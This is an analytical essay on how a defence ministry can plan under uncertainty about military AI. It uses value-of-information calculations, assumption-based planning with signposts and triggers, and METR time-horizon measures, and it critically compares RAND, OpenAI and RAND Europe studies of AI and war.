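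Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 29 − 18, or 11 points. If the probabilities are right, no trial, study or intelligence source can be worth more than that to this decision.

Real information is worth less than perfect information because it is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Even a flawless test of whether massed drone attacks work could not distinguish S2 from S3, since the attacks work in both. The ministry would buy B if the test showed that the attacks work and A if it showed that they don't.

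| What the ministry learns before ordering | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | 18 | 11 |
| Whether drones work, from a test that is always right | 20 | 9 |
| The same, from a test that is right 80% of the time | 23.9 | 5.1 |
| The same, from a test that is right 60% of the time | 27.8 | 1.2 |

The test that is right 80 per cent of the time would give a "yes" in 38 per cent of cases. More than a third of those would be false alarms, which would lead the ministry to buy B and lose 25 points instead of 10. A test that is right less than about 54 per cent of the time would have no value, because the ministry would do best to buy A whatever the result.

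Waiting also carries a risk. Suppose the 80 per cent test takes a year and delays new defences by as long. If the chance of war in that extra year is 10 per cent, and an unprepared country would lose 60 points more than a prepared one, the average loss from the delay is 6 points. The test is worth only 5.1 points, so the ministry should order now. At a 5 per cent chance of war, the average loss is 3 points and the ministry should wait for the result. Above about 18 per cent, the average loss is more than 11 points, and even perfect knowledge would not justify the delay.

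These calculations assume that the ministry cannot change its plan after placing an order. If it can, it does not have to choose between acting now and waiting to learn more.

### Assumption-based planning

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Planners start from an existing plan and look for what it takes for granted, without forecasting the most likely future. The method has five steps:

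- find the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future whose failure would force a significant change in the plan;
- identify the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the planning period;
- attach *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger;
- define *shaping actions*, which help to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better;
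- define *hedging actions*, which prepare the organisation for its failure.

Planners often leave their most dangerous assumptions unwritten. To find them, they can ask what would have to be true for each action in the plan to make sense. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them unstated. To find out which were vulnerable, the team told experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The experts had to guess what the Army was now doing, and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed what they thought might have changed.

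The ministry could apply the method to an assumption behind programme B, that human operators can keep pace with the enemy's drone attacks. Suppose each site has ten operators, and each takes 15 seconds to check a target and approve a shot. In a raid lasting five minutes, they can deal with

10 × 300 ÷ 15 = 200 targets

The operators can check 200 objects in five minutes, which is just enough for a raid of 200 drones. If better software lets the drones arrive within two minutes, the operators can check only 80. If the enemy adds a decoy for every drone, they can check only half of the 400 objects in five minutes. B's low loss in S2 depends on this assumption, and either change could plausibly happen within ten years.

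| How the assumption could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones arrive closer together | In any war, 100 drones reach one site within two minutes | Place sensors farther out, so that crews can start earlier | Test an automatic firing mode, but keep it locked |
| Decoys multiply the targets | In exercises, crews spend a third of their time on decoys | Improve the software that sorts drones from decoys | Stock spare radars and runway repair kits |
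| Jamming slows the crews | In exercises, approval takes 25 seconds instead of 15 | Protect the links between radars and crews | Train crews to work without the links |

The ministry cannot afford to take every action at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest that an action can wait if planners will get a warning before the assumption behind it fails, and if the warning will leave enough time to act. A two-minute raid would require 25 operators at each site. If the ministry can train the extra 15 in six months, it can wait for the signpost. But if engineers need four years to make sure that an automatic mode will not shoot down airliners, the ministry should start testing now, since Ukraine's AI-guided strikes reportedly rose tenfold in one year.

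A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a wild animal and should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if the ministry is trying to persuade its rivals to keep people in control of their weapons, its open preparations for automatic firing could make those rivals less willing to agree.

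They also describe how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would lose money if the Soviet Union opened up and sold cheap gas to Europe. Its planners listed people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Shell had made an extra effort to cut the platform's cost as a hedge. Successes like this are more likely to be reported, since companies that watched the wrong people have less reason to describe their experience.

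Evidence that the method works is limited. Dewar admits in a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, that the surprises the method has prevented are difficult to count. In the Army's case, the team found an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army then changed the doctrine to stress the importance of that lead, but the assumption never failed, so nobody found out how much the change would have helped.

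Planners using the method also usually examine one failed assumption at a time, because ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions where a particular combination clearly matters. Plans for AI-enabled conflict probably need more of these exceptions than most plans do, since one advance in software could overturn several assumptions at once.

### Equipment and decisions for a future nobody predicted

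Signposts help only if planners have thought of the right assumption. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) argues that long-range predictions about national security will keep failing, however much forecasters improve, and that the Pentagon should design its purchases accordingly. He recommends faster decisions, later commitment, factories that can switch products, adaptable and shorter-lived equipment, and more competition and variety.

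Deciding faster and committing later are compatible. If the ministry needs eight years to build a system for a war in year ten, it must choose by year two, but if it can build the system in three years, it can choose in year seven, with five more years of evidence. If it delays its choice without shortening production, it gets its defences later. Danzig would also leave some features open after a programme begins, especially software.

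His example of adaptable equipment is the B-52 bomber, essentially a large flying box that has carried weapons its designers could not have foreseen. He contrasts it with the F-22 fighter, which suits a narrow mission.

Shorter-lived equipment usually costs more per year of service. Suppose the ministry can buy a gun system that lasts 20 years for £100 million, or four successive five-year systems for £35 million each. If the threat does not change, the long-lived guns save £40 million. If a new kind of drone makes them useless after five years, the ministry must spend another £105 million on replacements, and the short-lived guns are £65 million cheaper overall. On these figures, the short-lived guns are the better buy if the chance of such a change is above 38 per cent. A chance that high is plausible for jammers and software, but much less so for runways.

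Danzig also suggests a way to watch for threats that nobody has listed. Detectors that look for known germs in the air can miss a new one, so he proposes regularly testing the blood of police officers and firefighters for signs of infection, whatever the cause. The exercise signpost about approval times works the same way. If crews start taking 25 seconds to approve a shot, the ministry knows the assumption may no longer hold, even if it does not yet know why.

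Danzig bases much of his case on comparisons with commercial products and on pilot projects. A car maker that switches models quickly can see from its sales whether it chose well, whereas a defence ministry may not find out until a war. His advice is still useful when the ministry cannot predict which assumption will fail, because it limits the damage from being wrong.

### Two triggers for advanced AI

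A signpost becomes a trigger once planners have decided how they will respond to it. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for revising plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The nearest public measure for the software trigger comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish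 a two-hour task in a few minutes.

The measure works only while the tasks are hard enough. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) added in March that none was longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any tested. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A planner waiting for a horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, could not have relied on the measure to show when a model had reached it.

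METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right and the trend continues, the horizon will reach two weeks in under four months and four weeks in just over seven months. The software trigger could therefore be met in 2027, which would leave the ministry time to revise a ten-year programme but not to build a factory before the next advance.

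METR's time horizons bear only indirectly on military power. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes, as METR itself acknowledges. A drone commander faces an enemy who tries to cause mistakes and exploit them. Models also showed weaknesses in judgement on METR's newer tasks. When models designed tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

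Even in software, AI may perform better on tests than at work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on OpenAI's own projects, the length of task its AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A ministry that uses the software trigger should treat it as a reason to re-examine its assumptions about drone software, not as evidence that the drones have improved.

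The research trigger is harder to observe. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data, such as laboratories' records of who or what wrote their code, are private. Newsroom America reports that a METR study suggesting AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic appeared only in heavily redacted form. The trigger's wording is also ambiguous. If AI writes 80 per cent of a laboratory's code but chooses only 10 per cent of its experiments, officials could disagree about whether the laboratory has passed the halfway mark. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may not speed up research, because laboratories might need it just to maintain their present pace.

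The research trigger could give the ministry a very early warning that progress is about to accelerate. But much of the acceleration might already have happened by the time outsiders could confirm the warning.

A trigger closer to the ministry's problem could use attacks on simulated networks, which are relevant to S3. For example, the trigger "An AI model completes the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range" would have been precise and public. But models completed the range sooner than the institute expected, so the trigger would have given no advance warning.

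### How triggers fail

Vague wording lets people argue about whether a trigger has been met. In one of the futures in the Army exercise, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Dewar and colleagues observe that even if the UN intervened in all of the next seven conflicts, this would not settle whether it had taken over that role. The ministry can avoid some of these arguments by specifying the number, the place and the source of the data in advance.

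Measurement error has a fairly small effect on when planners would notice a change. METR's margins have often been a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of 80 hours might really be 40 or 160. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error that large would make them notice the change less than four months early or late, and a dispute over what counts as a "project" could take longer than that to settle.

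An enemy will hide whatever it can, so signposts about its newest software are unreliable. It may also manipulate a trigger it knows about. If the ministry announces that it will respond to a raid of 100 drones, the enemy can send 90, or stage a raid of 100 elsewhere so that the ministry spends money on the wrong defence. Companies can distort public tests of AI too. Sarma and colleagues cite Meta, which tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for a public leaderboard and released a substantially different model.

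The ministry can keep its thresholds secret and require more than one signpost. Suppose it has three independent signposts, each with a 70 per cent chance of detecting a real change and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year.

| Rule for acting | Chance of detecting a real change | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signpost | 97% | 27% |
| At least two | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

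The first rule suits cheap precautions, such as training more operators, and the second suits expensive ones. The figures would be much worse if one deception could set off all three signposts, so at least one signpost should come from the ministry's own exercises, which an enemy cannot easily fake.

Officials may also see a trigger met and do nothing. Danzig describes how the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for MRAPs, armoured vehicles that American forces in Iraq needed for better protection against roadside bombs. A study he cites attributes the delay to resistance within the armed services. Some officers worried that the tall vehicles would tip over, and service leaders did not want to buy equipment for a kind of war they hoped would soon end. Some of these objections were reasonable, but Danzig criticises how long it took to settle them.

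Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They note that AI systems have already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. This is a good argument against committing to a large response in advance, but a weaker one against setting a deadline for making a decision.

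For the assumption about human operators, the ministry could set aside money for more operators beforehand and name one official to release it. If two of the three signposts appeared, the official would have 30 days to release the money or explain the refusal to the minister in writing. Allowing automatic firing should require a further decision, because otherwise an enemy could fake the signposts and so choose when the ministry's guns began to fire by themselves.

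## How published studies of AI and war have handled the uncertainty

An official who has 30 days to decide whether a trigger justifies new spending will probably read published studies of AI and war. Few of them address the ministry's exact problem, and a confident summary can hide how little evidence lies behind it. The official can ask six things of any of them:

- Which outcomes does it cover? A study of who wins air battles may leave out escalation.
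- Does it give probabilities, and if not, what words does it use instead?
- What evidence does it rest on: combat, tests, games, models, interviews or reasoning?
- Which assumptions decide the result, so that changing one would reverse it?
- What evidence would change the conclusion?
- Who paid for it, and what do they gain if readers believe it?

### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published their report in January 2026 as a "preliminary assessment". They divided warfare into four competitions and asked how AI could affect each.

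| Competition | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Quantity and quality | Cheap uncrewed systems could give quantity a significant edge, though expensive systems will keep important roles |
| Hiding and finding | AI will improve finding, but better deception could help to offset this |
| Central and dispersed command | A mixture of the two will remain desirable |
| Cyber offence and defence | AI could make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will always get through sometimes |

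These findings are about advantages within a war, not about whether the war starts, how long it lasts or how many people it kills. They use "could" and "will" instead of probabilities, and a minister may read "could" as anything from 10 to 70 per cent.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains how greater numbers can offset better aircraft. In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but under Lanchester's square law three times as many P-51Ds could match it, because 3² is 9. RAND's analysts think nine to one is probably about the best any side could achieve against a sophisticated rival. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If three times as many aircraft are enough, the larger fleet is also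 cheaper, because three robotic fighters would cost less than one J-20.

ScienceBlog writes that 950 cheap drones would beat 300 superior jets "every time". Under the square law, the drones do win, because 950² is more than 9 × 300², and about 300 of them survive. But the article also says the jets kill nine enemies for every jet lost, which is true under the square law only when the fleets are equal in size. Against 950 drones, the jets would begin by killing fewer than three for each loss. If they did kill nine for each loss whatever the numbers, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 jets.

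That second case is the linear law, under which strength is proportional to numbers. Which fleet is the better buy depends on the choice of law. Suppose the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s.

| Law | Drones needed to match 300 jets | Cost of the drones, in J-20s |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 900 | 191 |
| Linear | 2,700 | 574 |

Quantity remains the better buy unless the jets are more than 22 times as lethal under the square law, or more than 4.7 times as lethal under the linear law.

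RAND's second finding affects which law applies. If hiding improves, aircraft will spend longer searching for each target, which moves combat towards the linear law and weakens the case for quantity. The effect may be small, because aircraft in flight are harder to hide than lorries and cheap drones could serve as decoys. Even so, a planner should not treat the two findings as independent.

The calculation about a duel between air forces also leaves out their bases. In the CSIS wargames, Chinese missiles destroyed most of the lost American aircraft on the ground. Burdette and colleagues recommend exploring cheap uncrewed aircraft that need no runway. Such aircraft would help even if the calculation about air combat were wrong.

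The report's reasoning about hiding builds on Geist's argument about deception. ScienceBlog describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception as a continuous campaign. It would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead and reveal a few real units where that would add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, and AI could make the work systematic.

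This is a reasonable hypothesis, but famous successes are a biased sample, since few people remember deceptions that failed. An exercise could test it. Suppose one side hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys, and the other side's software marks 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the decoys, for a total of 36 objects, half of them real launchers. If deception software raised the share of decoys wrongly marked to 30 per cent, the searchers would have to strike 72 objects to destroy the same 18 launchers. If the share hardly changed in repeated exercises, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

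The finding on command depends on differences in information, not computing power. Frontline units and headquarters each know things the other does not, so even with better software at both levels, each still has information the other needs. This holds only while communications are limited, for example by jamming.

In cyber operations, attackers now need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect all of it. In the long term, AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. Another RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer 2026), stresses instead that AI eases the shortage of human experts, which has been the main barrier to cyberattacks having strategic results. Both can be right if attackers gain first and defenders later. But "in the long term" has no date, so a ministry worried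 about S3, in which drones and network attacks both succeed, cannot tell whether its war would come before or after the change. AI models broke into the UK's hardest simulated network in December 2026, before any such long-term benefit was visible.

RAND's reports are funded in different ways, so readers have to check each one separately. RAND has long worked for the American and British governments, but it used its own income and gifts to pay for *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), a report on a wargame about the AI race.

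### OpenAI's interviews with security leaders

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in February 2026, responded to this uncertainty by avoiding predictions about timelines and looking for the technical unknowns that AI companies could help resolve. They read existing research and interviewed senior people, 18 of whom they name. No interviewee felt able to predict the future or was sure of the best course of action.

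The paper groups its unknowns under three pathways by which AI could change relations between countries.

| Pathway | Unknowns listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | 3 | How far will AI lower the resources needed for a cyber or biological attack? |
| Resources for national power | 4 | Will computing capacity become decisive? |
| Understanding rivals | 5 | Can AI work out secrets from information that is not secret? |

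For the second pathway, they compare two ways in which AI might improve as a country spends more on it. A country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI programme if improvement is gradual, but is more tempted to attack early if a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage. They note that a game-theory model can make this comparison formal, but do not put numbers on it.

In an example of such a model with invented numbers, the trailing country loses 40 points if it attacks. By waiting, it loses 10 points if progress is gradual and 90 if it is abrupt. If the country puts the chance of abrupt progress at *q*, its expected loss from waiting is 10 + 80*q*, so attacking looks better once *q* passes 37.5 per cent. The danger of an attack therefore depends on the country's estimate, which an AI company's statements about its progress can raise or lower.

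The interviews are good evidence of what experienced officials worry about, but much weaker evidence of what AI will do. The paper does not report how many people held each view. All 18 interviewees, including OpenAI's own chief economist, worked or had worked in American institutions, so the sample has no Chinese, Russian or European official to say how a rival or an ally would react.

Pruet and colleagues also made two predictions, though they meant to avoid making any. The first is that deep learning, given enough computing power and data, will solve every challenge for which success can be measured. No failure could disprove this, because someone could always reply that there wasn't enough computing power. The second is that the debate over when much more capable AI will arrive is now mostly between two years and ten. They conclude that clarifying the date may not matter much, since institutions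 change slowly either way. But the date matters to a ministry whose interceptors take three years to build, because interceptors ordered now would arrive too late for a threat two years away.

The paper describes the importance of a technology that OpenAI sells. It proposes that governments track how much AI output a country can produce and how fast it could redirect its computing in an emergency. It also calls for closer collaboration with technology companies and more direct experience of AI among decision-makers. Each proposal may be sound, but OpenAI would benefit from all of them. In the paper's favour, it warns that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI, and it quotes sceptics who think AI might slow science down. Readers can give more weight to its list of unknowns than to its sense of urgency, because outsiders can check the list for gaps.

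### RAND Europe's ranking of risks

The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) to map the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. The team, from RAND's European arm, had one month to review the literature and interview 54 officials and experts. They call deep uncertainty one of their most important findings, but add that an initial ranking is possible and that planners should revise it as evidence improves.

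To make the ranking, the team selected ten issues, including deepfakes, bioweapons in the hands of non-state groups, nuclear stability and the prospect of AGI. It then assessed the impact each might have on a scale with three levels:

- *significant*: it could put a country at a disadvantage in hostile competition short of war;
- *severe*: it could put a country at a disadvantage in a conventional war;
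- *catastrophic*: it could bring catastrophe or threaten human existence.

The table of priorities has no column for likelihood. The ranking therefore considers what could happen without estimating how likely it is, as does Chorev and Predd's advice to prepare for AI crises. Ranking the issues this way is consistent with reporting deep uncertainty.

Whether the ranking holds depends on how it is used. Suppose a catastrophic issue would cause a loss of 1,000 points and a significant one a loss of 20. If the significant issue has a 30 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected loss is 6 points a year. The catastrophic issue has a higher expected loss only if its yearly chance is above 0.6 per cent. A team that does not know whether that chance is nearer 0.1 or 1 per cent cannot decide on this basis which issue to fund.

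The levels also mix the size of a harm with its setting. An attack on a country's banks in peacetime could do more damage than a small defeat in a conventional war, but it ranks lower on the scale. Black and colleagues also describe the issues as needing urgent action, which is partly a claim about how soon the harm could come, and so an unstated estimate of probability.

The ranking is sensible as a list of subjects for further study, and the ministries had asked for a first exploration. It also supports cheap measures that would help in many futures, such as talks with China to reduce the risk of escalation. It cannot support the study's advice to speed up investment in military AI, which is expensive and competes for funding with interceptors and runway repair. Mengesha and colleagues' capability-planning pilot came closer to what budgeting requires, because it examined which actions would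 work in each scenario.

The sponsors had an interest in that advice. The British government had published a strategy in 2022 to speed up its armed forces' use of AI, and officials gave the team feedback throughout. The advice could still be right, but its agreement with the sponsors' existing policy adds little evidence for that policy.

The promised revision has partly happened. The ten ranked issues did not include enemy attacks on military AI systems, so the ranking could not show how important such attacks might be. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), also commissioned by the British foreign ministry, examines how they could affect escalation and trust, and notes that earlier research had paid them little attention.

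James Black returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. He argues that military AI could make forces more lethal, change the balance between attack and defence, speed up the spread of weapons and strengthen non-state groups, and so increase instability "if not carefully managed". He also emphasises the social and organisational factors that shape how armies use the technology more than most writers do. The condition about management makes his main claim hard to test, because he could explain either a rise in instability or the lack of one by how well governments had managed AI. A reader could test the claim only if he defined careful management in advance.

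### The three studies side by side

| | Burdette and colleagues | Pruet and colleagues | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes covered | Advantage in four military competitions | Deterrence, national power, knowledge of rivals | Effects on society, the economy, world order and war |
| In place of probabilities | "Could" and "will" | A list of unknowns | Three levels of impact |
| Evidence | History, cost estimates, a combat model, theory | Interviews and published research | Interviews and published research |
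| Deciding assumption | The square law, with a ceiling on quality | How abruptly AI improves with computing | That severity can set priorities without likelihood |
| What would change the conclusion | Dearer drones, or decoys that fail in trials | Answers to 12 technical questions | Better evidence, of no stated kind |
| Interest to bear in mind | RAND has many government clients | OpenAI sells AI | The sponsors already wanted faster adoption |

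All three studies conclude that how well armed forces adapt will matter as much as the technology, or nearly as much. They are not independent evidence for this, because Pruet and colleagues cite both RAND studies, and RAND's president was among the people they interviewed. The conclusion is still plausible, and Ukraine's slow start with guided drones supports it.

### Probabilities they could have given

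RAND was right not to estimate the chance that quantity will beat quality in a future war, because nobody knows which law of combat will apply. But its argument also depends on the price of drones, which can be forecast. If a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, drones remain the cheaper way to match it under the square law of combat until their price rises by about 57 per cent. Defence ministries have decades of records of how much prices rise between the first estimate and delivery. RAND could have used these records to calculate a base rate for increases that large, especially as its analysts warn against loading cheap drones with expensive features.

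OpenAI's decision is harder to defend as a whole. No one could responsibly estimate the probability that AI will upset nuclear deterrence, but one step towards that outcome is narrow enough to forecast. Pruet and colleagues explain that superconductors can detect the magnetic traces of a submarine's hull, and that AI is helping researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, with no confirmed breakthrough so far. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an independent laboratory will confirm such a material by the end of 2028. A low estimate would not prove submarines safe, since there are other ways to find them, but a sharp rise would be a useful signpost.

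The paper contains most of a conditional forecast. It cites modelling by Epoch AI, a research group, in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Epoch had estimated in 2024 that the computing used for training was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a run of the necessary size is five to six years away. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would take more than eleven years. Readers could then debate the growth rate and whether 2,500 times is enough, which would be more productive than debating whether AGI is near.

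Black and colleagues declined to predict the most likely course of AI because such predictions "are likely to be wrong". If ten courses are equally likely, any one a forecaster picks does have a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, but the forecaster can still give each of the ten a probability. The team could not have done this well for every issue in one month, and false precision would have been worse than giving no probabilities. But it could have asked the 54 informed people available to it five short questions, such as whether a deepfake would lead any government to raise its military alert before the end of 2026, and published the spread of answers for the ministries to score now.
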